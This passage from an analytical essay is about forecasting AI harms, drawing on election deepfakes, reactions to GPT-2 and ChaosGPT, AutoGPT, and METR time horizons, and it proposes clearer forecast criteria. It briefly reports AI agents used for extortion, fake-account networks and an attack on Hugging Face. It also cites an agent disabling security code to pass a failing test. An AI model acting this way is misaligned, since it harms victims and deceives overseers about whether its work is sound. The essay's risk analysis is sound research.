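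The American midterms of 2026 fit this reading so far. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race in Texas. His win doesn't show that the deepfakes had no effect, because it was a single race in a bad year for the other party. Agents might also make distribution easier by running large networks of fake accounts, although the commercial network that used Claude for this in 2025 never produced a viral post.

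### Three lessons people have drawn

Some people concluded from episodes like these that alarm about weak tools damages credibility. François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the danger of automated text was worth debating but warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky. In 2023, Dataconomy told its readers that ChaosGPT might cause a nuclear meltdown. The agent posted some tweets but caused no meltdown, so those readers had good reason to discount the next such article.

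These reactions show that people were annoyed, but not that anyone later ignored a sound warning because of GPT-2 or ChaosGPT. Even when a warning about an unlikely event is sound, the event usually doesn't happen. Someone who correctly identifies ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance, has a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen. Forecasters lose more credibility when they warn about a current tool and anyone can try it and find that the warning is wrong. Bengio and the Center for AI Safety avoided this in 2023 by saying plainly that existing systems couldn't yet cause the catastrophes they described.

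Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accepted that AI hadn't caused the catastrophe some people feared in the 2024 elections, but warned that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". The record on agents supports this warning better than the record on elections does. Vice reasonably concluded that people had little to fear from ChaosGPT, but just over two years later a criminal was using Claude Code for extortion.

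It is harder to show that AutoGPT's failures misled anyone who mattered. ARC Evals refused to extend its reassuring result to later models, and the Metaculus forecasters were too pessimistic. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI blames missing monitoring and poor communication, and the events of 2023 aren't needed to explain either. Taking comfort from AutoGPT's failures is an error in reasoning, but how much damage it did is unknown.

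A different lesson is that the pace of AI's effects on society depends more on adoption and institutions than on capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

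Chatbots' answers about voting show how low adoption can limit harm. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults reported asking a chatbot about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were mostly accurate 92% to 95% of the time. If each adult in that 8% had asked one such question, about one American adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer, compared with between one in 20 and one in 12 if every adult had asked.

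Slow adoption explains much less about AutoGPT. Thousands of people ran it despite the awkward installation and were disappointed because the model wasn't good enough. OpenClaw then spread rapidly among individuals who didn't need an employer's permission. Criminals don't wait for institutions to adapt either, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. For hacking, capability seems to have determined how soon harm occurred.

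The evidence better supports Kapoor and colleagues on the size of the losses. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails, the most neglected defence against AI risks. The agents of 2025 and 2026 were capable enough to do serious damage, but losses stayed fairly small where victims could restore their data or rebuild their machines, as Lemkin and Hugging Face did.

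### Writing a better forecast

Forecasters should condition on the model's capability rather than on the agent framework. Metaculus's 2023 question was about "an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT", although GPT-4 limited those systems more than the code around it did. With a measure such as METR's time horizon, a forecaster can now estimate separately when a capability will arrive and what harm would follow. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model with a certain time horizon comes out this year, and the chance of a specified harm is 50% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. If the model comes out in January, the forecaster can move to about 50% without redoing the other estimates. Separate estimates also make it easier to tell whether a bad forecast was wrong about the technology or about what people would do with it.

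Forecasters should also fix thresholds in advance, so that nobody can later choose the meaning of "significant" that makes their forecast look best. Mowshowitz asked in April 2023 whether anyone would name the event that would make them start to worry, and a graded scale is a practical way to answer. Al Hasan and Biswas used five levels. Level 1 covers trivial matters of style, level 3 covers silent problems such as disabling security code to get past a failing test, and level 5 covers immediate, irreversible harm. The scale works for software projects, but its top level is too low for public forecasts because it already includes a wasted $2,400. A forecaster could add bands for losses above $10,000, $1 million and $100 million, with a separate scale for deaths, and give a probability for each.

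Accidents and misuse need separate forecasts because they grow for different reasons. Accidents depend on how many steps agents take and what they have permission to change, while misuse depends on how often they can finish a harmful task and how much help they get from a person. Hijacked agents also need their own forecast, and after 2026, break-ins during safety and security tests need one too.

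Finally, a forecast should name the source that will settle it. Wired listed 78 election deepfakes, while the German Marshall Fund listed 133 for a period starting in September 2023. A question about "the number of election deepfakes" would have had at least two answers. Counts from any source also rise when more people use agents and report problems, so a rate per user or per task is better wherever someone publishes the number of users or tasks.

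Al Hasan and Biswas already follow much of this advice. They name their sources, remove duplicate reports and keep accidents separate from attacks. Two trained annotators independently classified test batches of 30 and 39 reports. Their agreement with the lead researcher was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study counts past failures and doesn't predict future ones, but other researchers could repeat the procedure a year later to check a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test agents regularly on long, messy tasks, which could measure capability on work that METR's time horizon covers poorly.

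Forecasters following all of this advice could predict whether the AI Incident Database will list an accident in which an agent cost an outside organisation at least $1 million. The listing would have to appear within 12 months of METR first reporting a time horizon of at least 40 hours for a public model. A second forecast could apply the same criteria to deliberate misuse. Both would need a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks again, as it did in 2026.
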